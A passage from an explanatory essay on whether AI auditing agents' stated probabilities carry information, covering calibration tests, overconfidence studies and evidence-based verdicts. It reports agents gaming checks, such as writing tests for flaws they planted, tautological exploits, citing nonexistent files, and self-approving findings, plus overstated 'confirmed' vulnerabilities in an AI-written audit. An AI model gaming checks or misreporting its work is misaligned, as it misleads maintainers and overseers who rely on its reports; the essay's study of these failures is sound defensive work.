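The placement of the bins matters as well as their number. Both scales have seven bins, but rounding to the equal bins worsened superforecasters' scores by 40% on average, while rounding to the official terms worsened them by 6%. The official scale has narrow ranges at the ends, where a few percentage points make a large proportional difference. In the top equal bin, a forecast of 99% becomes 92.9%, which worsens its expected score by 38%. The official top term covers 95 to 99%, and rounding the same forecast to the term's midpoint of 97% worsens the score by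 4%. Most forecasters lose very little accuracy when their forecasts are rounded to seven well-placed terms.

The losses also varied along the probability scale. With seven equal bins, rounding worsened superforecasters' scores by an average of 86% at the two ends and only 1.8% in the middle. For all forecasters together, rounding the most extreme forecasts worsened the mean score by 3.4% but slightly improved the median. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, rounding these forecasts improved both the mean and the median. Some of these forecasters had evidently been overconfident, and rounding made their forecasts less extreme.

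Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many bins each person could use before adding more made no detectable difference. The average superforecaster could use about 11. People could use more bins if they were more accurate, answered more questions, had the training or worked in a team, but education and numeracy had almost no relationship to the number. A scale that suits an agent today may therefore be too coarse for a more accurate successor.

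### How far the result carries over to an agent's findings

The project did not randomly assign anyone to forecast in words, so it shows only what is lost when someone rounds a number afterwards. People who had only words to choose from might have thought about the questions differently. This matters little if a program computes the label from the agent's number, but it matters more if the agent has to choose "high" or "low" directly. A designer who wants the agent to choose labels directly should have it report the same findings once with labels and once with numbers.

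The forecasts were about future events with clear resolution rules and were made, on average, 76 days before the questions closed. An agent's finding is usually about a present fact, such as whether the upload function lets a file escape its directory. Friedman and colleagues expected that it would be easier to assign precise probabilities to present facts, so rounding would reduce accuracy more, but they had no data on this.

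I would put more weight on another difference, which is that an agent can often go and check.

A conclusive test of a finding at 82% lowers its expected score from 0.148 to zero. Grouping forecasts into seven equal bins moves each one by at most 7.1 points, which adds at most 0.005 to its expected score. The test therefore improves the score nearly thirty times as much as reporting the exact figure can. When an agent can test a finding quickly, its time is better spent on the test than on choosing between 80% and 85%.

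The study tested binned probabilities rather than evidence categories, but a reader who has only an evidence category and its hit rate also loses accuracy. In the earlier example of 200 candidate flaws, the "indicated" verdict covered 20 findings that were 40% likely to be real and 50 that were 6% likely. Giving all 70 their overall hit rate of 16% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.109 to 0.132, or by about 22%. This loss matters only to readers whose choices it changes. In the example, the extra detail saved Reader A 20 hours and Reader B none.

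### Whether fine numbers imply too much rigour

Many intelligence analysts have objected on principle to stating probabilities as numbers. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction" when the analyst is relying on gut feeling either way. The US National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend."

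Friedman and colleagues reply that this is an empirical question. If the finer distinctions were arbitrary, removing them would do no harm on average, but in the tournament data it did. They add that an analyst who picks a term from the official list must already have placed the judgment roughly on a numerical scale. They also think analysts should keep the finer distinctions because nobody knows in advance which decisions will depend on a shift from 70% to 80%.

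The reply refutes the claim that subjective probabilities can't convey fine detail. It doesn't show that a particular agent's probabilities do, and it leaves open whether readers trust a precise figure more than they should, which would take experiments on readers to settle. Developers of forecasting agents have favored numerical probabilities. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training such agents, includes a prompt that tells the model to distinguish 0.6 from 0.7, the distinction Lowenthal doubted. But a model told to be precise can add digits whether or not it has the information to justify them.

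### How good AI forecasters are now

The best AI forecasters now perform about as well as skilled professionals. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions, and it hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professionals, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20 points. Four professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals.

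ForecastBench, another live benchmark, has produced a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, and that some AI systems may be copying market prices. These objections are fair, but the Metaculus tournament used fresh forecasts from a team of professionals and also found almost no gap.

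An accurate forecaster can still be poorly calibrated. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on 287 questions dated July 1, 2026. In this backtest, the events had already resolved, but the agents could search only material from before that date. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of about 0.17 and 0.18. But when the researchers sorted the forecasts into ten bins and compared the average forecast in each with the share of events that happened, the average gap was 5.8 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Claude Opus 5.5.

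Developers can reduce such gaps by rewarding a model for accurate probabilities during training, which cut one model's average gap from 11 points to 4.3 in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026). A simpler method adjusts a model's stated probabilities with a curve fitted to past outcomes, without retraining the model. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's results and outside research, this improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Judging by the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, models take about a year to improve that much. The improvement is also several times what an agent would lose by grouping its forecasts into seven equal bins, if those forecasts were spread evenly over the scale.

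A designer should therefore correct the calibration of an agent's unrounded numbers before deciding exactly how many bins to use. Rounding first would erase distinctions that the correction could have made useful. The report can show a label as long as the system stores the number behind it. If an agent approaches the superforecasters' skill in its own field, three levels will probably be too few. Results on news events can't establish whether three levels are too few for code audits, but a team can repeat the rounding test on its own resolved findings.

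Models also round their own confidence estimates. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined six models that stated their confidence in answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, mostly round numbers. Similarly, about three-quarters of the tournament forecasters' forecasts were multiples of five. A designer should check which values an agent uses before setting the category boundaries. GPT-5.2's most common value was 95, which it gave in 42% of cases, so a scale whose top term begins at 95% would have its most important boundary at that value.

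## Testing whether an agent's probabilities carry information

Rounding a probability loses information only if the probability carried some. An agent will give a probability for every finding if instructed to, and a reader can't tell from "82%" alone whether it reflects the evidence or a habit of writing numbers in the eighties. A team can find out by comparing the agent's past probabilities with what turned out to be true.

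### The test, step by step

1. Collect resolved findings, which are findings whose truth someone has since settled. Decide in advance what will count as "true", and save each verdict and probability before anyone checks the finding.
2. Plot stated probabilities against observed rates. Sort the findings into bins by stated probability, then mark each bin's average probability and the share of its findings that were real. A calibrated agent's points lie near the diagonal, and an overconfident agent's points lie below it.
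3. Compute the AUROC for all the findings together, then separately within each verdict.
4. Recalibrate on half of the findings, by fitting a curve that turns the agent's stated probabilities into ones that match the outcomes.
5. Apply that curve to the other half. Compute the Brier score there, and compare it with the score from giving every finding the hit rate of its verdict.

The sample in the first step has to include findings that the agent rated low. If maintainers investigate only findings above 80%, they won't learn how many of the findings it rated at 20% are real flaws. Some agents also give a different figure each time they are asked. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of models working at a computer's command line, therefore asked each model for five estimates per task and used their mean.

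Researchers usually condense the plot in the second step into one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between stated and observed rates, weighted by the number of findings in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

Here n_b is the number of the N findings in bin b, p̄_b is their average stated probability, and ȳ_b is the share of them that were real. An ECE of 0.10 means the agent's stated probabilities are off by 10 percentage points on average.

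The third step examines the probabilities within each verdict, because the verdicts alone can produce a high AUROC. In the earlier example of 200 candidate flaws, the three verdicts had hit rates of 90%, 16% and 2%. An agent that gave each flaw the hit rate of its verdict as a probability would have an AUROC of 0.90. But those probabilities would add no information, because anyone who had the verdicts and hit rates could have filled them in.

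A common curve for the fourth step is Platt scaling, which fits two constants, a and b, to past outcomes:

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With a = −2 and b = 1, a stated 90% becomes 55%, and a stated 50% becomes 12%. If b is positive, the curve always rises, so the findings stay in the same order and the AUROC doesn't change.

The fifth step needs fresh findings because a curve can fit one set of cases and fail on the next. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli and colleagues (2026) fitted Platt scaling on one set of questions and tested it on another. On trivia questions, it raised GPT-4's ECE from 0.10 to 0.23 and GPT-4o's from 0.09 to 0.23, while their AUROCs did not change. The two halves should also come from different codebases or months, because findings from one codebase often share a mistake, and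 a random split would put that mistake in both halves.

### How many findings the test needs

Suppose n findings in a bin each have a probability p of being real. In 95% of samples, the observed share will fall within this distance of p:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 100 findings reported at 80%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.04, or about 8 percentage points. An agent whose "80%" findings prove real 73 times out of 100 may therefore be perfectly calibrated. With 25 findings, the margin is about 16 points, and reducing it to about 4 points requires 400 findings.

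Those numbers are for one bin, so a reliable plot with ten bins may need a thousand resolved findings. A smaller team can start by subtracting the share of findings that were real from the average stated probability, which uses every finding at once. Thirty findings are enough to show that an agent overstates its probabilities by 40 percentage points.

The formula assumes independent findings. If an agent reports the same coding pattern in ten places and is either right or wrong about all ten, those findings count as one.

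### Coding agents that judged their own work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues ran most of this test in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026). GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs that typically change about 100 lines across four files. A second agent running on the same model then estimated the probability that the claim "this attempt solves the task" was true.

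The researchers collected estimates at three stages. Before the work, the assessing agent could read the task and the code but could not run anything. During the work, it saw what the first agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. After the work, it reviewed the finished patch, again without running tests. In a variant of this review, the researchers prompted the agent to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving its estimate.

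| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks solved** | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
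| Brier score after the work | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score after looking for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score from always stating the true rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

All three models' average estimates were at least twice their actual success rates. The last row shows p(1 − p), where p is the share of tasks solved. This is the score for reporting p on every patch, and it is better than the score of every estimate in the study. For example, GPT-5.2-Codex solves about a third of such tasks, and writing "35%" on every patch would have scored far better than the estimates the agent gave after reading the patch.

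The AUROCs for estimates made after the work are close to the 0.5 of random guessing. They are also imprecise because there were only 100 tasks, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.46 to 0.70. Estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better for all three models, though each difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, which involved a browser's dark mode, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it was unsure it could find a particular setting's name. After seeing a tidy patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

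Estimates of success fell during the work in 97% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.5 and 71% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but larger falls did not indicate failure. Claude's estimates fell further on average in attempts that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38), and the size of GPT-5.2-Codex's falls had no significant relationship with the outcome. Halfway through, Claude's average estimate was 37%, only ten points above the true success rate. The average alone would have suggested that the model had become more realistic, but its estimates distinguished successes from failures barely better than chance (AUROC 0.52).

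### What the bug-finding prompt changed

The prompt to look for bugs lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points, sometimes for a good reason. One patch that also failed was supposed to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct because the one-line change matched the code around it. The agent that had to look for bugs followed the data further, saw that a later function would drop the new field, and gave it 25%.

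When agents are overconfident, lowering every estimate by the same amount also improves calibration, even if the agent has learned nothing about any particular patch. To separate this effect from real bug detection, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell on good and bad patches. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on bad patches and 8 on good ones, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. This suggests that the search for bugs found real problems, although neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 12 points on bad patches and 11 on good ones, so the prompt lowered them almost uniformly, at more than twice the cost per review.

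### Good calibration with almost no information

The researchers then found a simpler way to improve GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration. They applied Platt scaling to its estimates from the ordinary review, which were among the worst in the study. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. Many papers use ECE as their main measure, and by that measure the scaled estimates were nearly perfect.

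Rescaling made the numbers hardly more useful. It did not change their order, so the AUROC was still 0.58. It moved estimates that averaged 73% down towards 35% and left little spread between them, because patches rated 90% were only slightly more likely to succeed than patches rated 60%. If the original scores followed bell curves for both successes and failures, perfectly rescaled estimates with this AUROC would mostly lie between 29% and 42%. Their Brier score would be about 0.22, compared with 0.23 for assigning 35% to every patch.

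A reader would gain very little from such a report. Someone who acts above 10% would act on every patch, and someone who acts above 60% would act on none, just as they would without the numbers. The flat agent that put 50% on all ten findings had the same defect, but it is harder to spot here because the numbers vary and an ECE of 0.01 looks like proof of quality. Rescaling was still worth doing, since about a third of the patches work, not 73%, but the report can state this once at the top for all the patches.

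King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, which compares ways to estimate whether an agent has completed its task. One method used the probability that a second language model assigned to the text of the agent's final action. It looked well calibrated but separated successes from failures barely better than chance.

### Results for newer models

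Later models also misjudge their own work, though not all in the same direction. *AgentTime* (2026) asked coding agents to predict their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points, and their predictions correlated little with their results. In a second experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that passed fewer than half of the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. A team that applied a correction fitted to Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 might have lowered estimates that were already too low.

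The same stated confidence can also correspond to different accuracy in different models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models a quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 97% of the questions right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84%. Claude Fable 5 also got 97% right, with an average confidence of only 89%. GPT-5.6 Sol's excellent calibration on this quiz is weak evidence of its calibration on harder work. When Sánchez gave it a folder of financial documents to search, its accuracy was 83% when the folder held only the relevant files and 79% when it held other files too.

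The largest gap between predicted and actual success comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 that were well posed and still open, it gave itself an average chance of 62% but solved only nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering "50%" every time.

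Yet its AUROC was 0.71. It solved four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70. Like the inflating agent in the table of ten findings, it gave numbers that were far too high but in a useful order. With only nine successes, a standard approximation puts the AUROC between about 0.5 and 0.9, and several of the solved problems were closely linked. If the order holds up on new problems, rescaling would turn these estimates into useful probabilities, which it could not do for GPT-5.2-Codex.

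Models seem to do better when they forecast events in the world, as in the backtest on news questions described earlier. An agent's forecasting record therefore can't replace a test of its audit findings.

### Why the stated numbers go wrong

Some of the error comes from the tools an agent uses. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with tools it had been told about but not trained to use, and with tools it had been trained to use. They looked only at questions the model got wrong in all three conditions. On one set of factual questions, average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 88% without a search tool to 95% after training with one. On a set of mathematics problems, it fell from 97% without a code interpreter to 89% after training with one.

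The researchers think search results inflate the model's certainty because they are noisy and ambiguous. Running code gives definite feedback that keeps its reasoning grounded. In an audit, reading documentation and similar bug reports is like searching, while running the exploit is like running code. The most inflated numbers are therefore likely to be on findings that the agent has researched at length but never tested. The effect of code was modest, though, since confidence in wrong answers was still 89%.

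A stated confidence may also measure something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". In four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, the stated confidence predicted that choice clearly better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The probability the model had assigned to its chosen option while answering predicted correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

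A model that hides its low-confidence answers will produce this pattern even if its confidence is a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness. To check for this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but barely predicted whether the answer was right. The gap between commitment and correctness also appeared in four reasoning models, including Kimi K2 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. If the same holds for audits, "95%" partly means that the agent would include the finding in its report, which the reader already knows.

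An agent can also become more willing to answer while its stated probability barely changes. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 frontier models whether a price would rise over a period so short that the answer was close to a coin flip. The models could give a probability, search for more information, or decline because nobody could know. They answered 6.5% of the time when shown only the question, and 54% of the time when also shown a professional-looking panel of market indicators. In a further experiment, they answered 24.5% of the time with no panel, 37.6% with a real panel, and 36.8% with a panel of invented figures. The stated probabilities barely changed, and they scored worse than a forecast of the base rate.

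Counting any answer as a commitment is generous here. Even with the full panel, only 7.5% of responses gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%, and an answer of "52%" about a coin flip would not badly mislead a client. The effect also varied across the 12 models. Three responded strongly, four never answered, and three answered regardless of the panel. Still, an agent that reads another thousand lines of logs might move from "possible" to "confirmed" without changing its probability. A team can prevent this by requiring a specific piece of evidence for each verdict.

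### Estimating confidence from the whole work record

Besides asking the agent for a probability, we can estimate one from the record of its work, which shows where it hesitated, what it tested and what it gave up on. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) computed 48 features from such records, including the number of steps and how the model's word-by-word probabilities changed along the way. They fitted a simple statistical model that turns these features into a probability of success, and tested it with GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and several open models.

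| Benchmark | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, from the record | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, from the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On the first two benchmarks, the record contained information that was missing from the stated numbers. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE fell by 95% while the AUROC hardly changed, so rescaling could also have provided most of the improvement. The method needs a few hundred labelled records and access to the model's word-by-word probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

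In King and colleagues' method, a language model splits the claim "the agent completed its task" into smaller claims, such as "the reported bug is gone" and "the change introduced no new defects". It attaches evidence from the record to each one and labels the evidence as supporting the claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified. If the agent repaired a loop, for example, a run with the right output would count as support, and an abandoned attempt to install the test suite would leave the claim unverified. A model then estimates a probability for each small claim, and a program multiplies the probabilities.

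The researchers applied this method to work by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. On all three benchmarks, it had a lower ECE and Brier score than asking a model directly, and it cost 4 to 7 cents per estimate. A prompt describing the same reasoning did not do as well. For an audit report, this suggests first working out what the agent has verified, then deriving the probability from that.

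Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the small claims fail independently. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show that an agent can be well calibrated on each step but not on the whole task, because one early mistake can spoil everything after it. They also found that, across four models, agents' stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline based only on the number of steps taken. Any team running the test should include a crude baseline like this one.

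### Training agents to give better numbers

Developers can also train the agent itself. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to output, at every step, its confidence that the whole task would succeed. The reward for a confidence c was 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed.

This reward is 1 minus the Brier penalty. It follows from the formula given earlier for rounding a forecast that the model's average reward is highest when it states the true probability. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

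On recorded attempts in three simulated environments, training raised the AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. The exact form of the reward made little difference. But a formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output scored 0.79–0.86, matching or beating the trained model in two of the three environments. Long attempts fail more often, and the model had learned, in part, to detect them.

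Hathidara then trained the model on live tasks, and the ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model improved mostly at recognizing difficult tasks from the first step. It still struggled to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An auditing agent with the same strengths might report lower probabilities in codebases where it often errs. That would be useful, but a team could get much of the same benefit by publishing a hit rate for each codebase.

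Rewards for calibration can also encourage the wrong behaviour. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer, minus the squared error of its confidence. At 0% confidence, correct and wrong answers then both earn nothing. Xuan and colleagues worried that a model could settle for giving wrong answers with low confidence, so they designed a reward in which every correct answer earns at least 1 point and no wrong answer earns more than 0. Trained with this reward, three small Qwen models cut their ECE by as much as 68% and raised their AUROC by as much as 17%, with little loss of accuracy. The higher AUROC shows that the models got better at giving correct answers more confidence than wrong ones, which they could not have done by lowering every confidence equally.

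### A number at the end or a marker on the way

A developer can instead train a model to flag doubt when it arises. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained one version of a model to end each answer with a confidence score and another to insert an "uncertain" marker during its reasoning. The second version received the highest reward for a correct answer without a marker, followed by a correct answer with one, a wrong answer with one, and a wrong answer without one.

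Training the confidence score reduced the ECE from 0.38 to 0.05 without hurting accuracy. In a separate comparison, 3% of wrong answers had a confidence above 50% after this training, compared with 69% after temperature scaling, a simpler relative of Platt scaling with a single constant. With the marker and a small classifier that read the model's internal state, the system sent 88% of wrong answers for a further look-up, up from 15% before training.

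The two versions were about equally accurate when their signals decided which questions to look up. The version with the score answered 41.6% of questions correctly and looked up 48% of them, while the version with the marker answered 40.9% correctly and looked up 61%. The score was therefore more efficient for deciding whether to trust a finished answer, but the marker shows where the doubt lies. In the upload example, a marker beside "the framework does not clean file names" would show the maintainer which assumption to check, which "82%" can't do. Guo and colleagues tested only factual questions, so the same training may not work for code audits.

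Even probabilities that have tested well can be unreliable on unfamiliar material. Abbasli and colleagues' method for scoring individual claims gave GPT-4o an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.006 on trivia. The ECE was 0.41 on questions designed around common misconceptions, because the model repeated the misconceptions confidently. An agent auditing code could make a similar error if it relied on a comment that wrongly marks an input as already checked.

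### When a number has earned its place

A report should give a probability for each finding only if those probabilities predict outcomes on held-out cases better than the hit rate for the finding's verdict does. The team uses the first half of its resolved findings to calculate the hit rate for each verdict and fit the recalibration curve. On the second half, it computes two Brier scores for each verdict, one using the hit rate for every finding and one using the agent's recalibrated probabilities. Because of the recalibration, an agent that inflates all its probabilities can still pass if it gives higher ones to the findings that are more likely to be correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of its own patches would probably fail this test.

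The difference also has to be larger than chance would produce. In the example of 200 candidate flaws, good probabilities lowered the Brier score of the "indicated" findings by 0.023. That class has only 70 findings, so the margin of error on this difference is about 0.03, larger than the difference itself. The team would need about 250 resolved "indicated" findings in the second half for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

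The team should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools. Until the probabilities pass the test, the system can store them for the next one, while the report gives each verdict with its hit rate and leaves out the probabilities for individual findings.

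## Defining verdicts by the evidence that earns them

A hit rate is informative only if the verdict means the same thing each time. If an agent writes "confirmed" on one finding because a test reproduced the flaw and on another because the code looked wrong, the hit rate for "confirmed" does not measure the reliability of either kind. In May 2026, an AI-written audit of curl, a file-transfer program, listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". The project's security team spent several hours reviewing them and accepted one.

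### Writing the list

A verdict should name an observation that someone else can repeat. SSVC, for example, reserves "active" for shared, observable evidence of attacks. A maintainer can check the verdict "A test on the current version writes a file outside the upload directory" by running the test, but can't check "The agent is satisfied that the flaw is real" in this way.

The list below would suit the upload flaw. A program reads the conditions from top to bottom and assigns the first verdict that fits.

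| Verdict | Condition | What the maintainer does next |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence conflicts | The trace and the test disagree | Finds out which one is wrong |
| Confirmed | A test on the unmodified code writes a file outside the directory | Repairs the code |
| Checked, not found | The agent completed a trace or a test and found no flaw | Closes the finding, or asks for a different test |
| Traced, not reproduced | The trace reaches the write call with nothing in the way, but no test has run | Runs a test |
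| Could not check | The agent completed neither a trace nor a test | Supplies whatever was missing |

The trace and the test can each show the flaw, show no flaw or fail to finish. That makes nine combinations, and the table assigns each exactly one verdict.

Many reports would group "checked, not found", "could not check" and "evidence conflicts" under "not confirmed", so the maintainer might close a finding that nobody had tested. Cloudflare found a similar problem in its control program, which recorded an empty run as a success when an error from a model provider arrived as ordinary text. Its system now treats any hunting agent that finishes without findings as "shallow" and runs the task again.

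Even a completed search that finds nothing is weak evidence that code has no bugs. In Cloudflare's first version, a single run found only about half the bugs that several runs found together. An agent that reports "checked, not found" should therefore also report what it tried.

Unassessed findings need their own label too. According to *Scrutinize our assessments*, curl's maintainers tag each incoming report ASSESS, then change the tag to NONE, LOW or MEDIUM once they have judged the security risk. They will reassess if someone gives a convincing argument against the tag.

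The report should also record who made each judgment. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines three severity ratings for a finding, one each from Claude, an outside security firm and the software's maintainer. The curl audit would have been accurate if it had listed five vulnerabilities as "confirmed by the agent" and none yet as "confirmed by the maintainers".

### How Cloudflare's agents earn "confirmed"

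Cloudflare's discovery system puts several checks between an agent's suspicion and a confirmed finding:

1. The hunting agent states who the attacker is and which boundary the flaw lets them cross. The order of the fields in the report form forces it to do this before it can file anything.
2. The agent supplies a test that demonstrates the flaw on the original, untouched code, along with a proposed patch.
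3. Ordinary code, with no model involved, checks that the cited files and paths exist and that the test and the patch are syntactically valid.
4. A separate agent tries to disprove the finding. It can't file findings of its own. Cloudflare warns that a hunting agent left to grade its own work will approve everything.

Findings that survive go to a second system, which runs on a different model. An agent in that system looks through the company's wiki, tickets and configuration to judge whether an attacker could reach each flaw in production.

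Cloudflare's stated rule is that a finding without a working test is fake. Its published categories are less strict, because they include "needs repro" for plausible findings that a person has to reproduce by hand. That category works like "could not check" and is more accurate than calling those findings fake.

Cloudflare gave these lifetime counts in June 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates | 20,799 |
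| Survived validation | 12,057 |
| In the shared pool, after another system added its findings | 13,841 |
| Removed from the pool as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Removed as low risk or filed against the wrong code | 1,154 |
| Left for engineering teams to act on | 7,245 |

The counts show how many candidates each stage removed, not how many of the remaining 7,245 are real. Cloudflare also reports that its validation step now rejects 11% of candidates, down from 40%, and credits the better background information given to hunting agents. A more lenient validator would produce the same drop, so someone would have to check a sample of accepted and rejected findings by hand to tell the two explanations apart. Cloudflare doesn't claim to know how many flaws it misses, since nobody has a list of every real bug in a codebase.

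### Rules met in form only

An agent can follow the wording of a rule without providing the evidence the rule is meant to require. Cloudflare encountered several versions of this problem, and each needs a different check.

| What the agent submits | What catches it |
|---|---|
| A working test for a flaw that the agent itself put into the code | Running the test on a fresh copy of the original |
| A test that proves a tautology, such as that a function for running commands runs commands | Requiring a named attacker and a boundary that they cross |
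| A working exploit that rests on a nonsensical attacker | A separate agent that tries to disprove the finding |
| A reference to a file that doesn't exist | Ordinary code that looks up the path |
| A patch that doesn't repair the flaw | Running the same test before and after the patch |

When Cloudflare prepares a repair, it uses the before-and-after test, which must fail on the old code and pass on the new. The same comparison would be useful earlier, as evidence for the finding itself, because a tautological test doesn't depend on the flaw and will usually give the same result on both versions.

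These checks help little if every agent shares a false belief about how people use the software. If the hunting agent and its critic both assume that any visitor can upload archives, when only administrators can, the finding will pass with a valid test. This is a good reason to use a different model and fresh information about the live system, as Cloudflare does in its second stage.

### From a verdict's record to a probability

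A verdict's hit rate can stand in for a probability, but only for the claim that reviewers settled. They settled two claims about each of the 1,752 findings with the 90.6% confirmation rate. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had rated all of them high or critical in severity. Anthropic's May 2026 update reports how the ratings held up when outside firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed them:

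| Claim | Upheld | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw is real | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| The flaw is real and its severity is high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |

A maintainer who reads "critical vulnerability" and remembers the 90.6% will overestimate the chance of an emergency by nearly 30 points. Severity ratings are probably too high more often than too low. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes 27 findings in which 14 severity ratings were wrong, 13 of them too high. It explains that severity depends on how people deploy the software and what access an attacker already has, which are seldom clear from the source code.

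Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate from the 1,752 reviewed cases to all 6,202 findings the model had rated high or critical, and concluded that nearly 3,900 would hold up. With 1,752 cases, chance would move the rate by only about two percentage points. How the cases were chosen matters far more, and the update does not describe random selection. If reviewers started with the findings that were easiest to reproduce, the other 4,450 would hold up less often. If 40% of those held up, the total would be about 2,900.

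An earlier, smaller sample had looked better. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie (2026) cite Anthropic's April figure of 89% agreement on severity, from 198 reviewed findings. They object that nobody could tell whether the published examples were representative without knowing the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output. The May figures partly address this objection, but only for findings that the model rated as serious.

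By November 2, 2026, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and judged 94.2% of those reviewed valid, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard. The rate has stayed high over a much larger sample, but the firms still review the severe findings first. "Valid" also includes duplicates and bugs the maintainer will probably never fix, and Anthropic notes that reviewers can be mistaken.

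A batch of less severe findings gave a very different result. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer, meaning a script or program that triggers the problem. The service had rated one of them medium and 44 low. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts: five vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three reports that were not bugs at all and one that was completely wrong. (Its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability that it warned about.)

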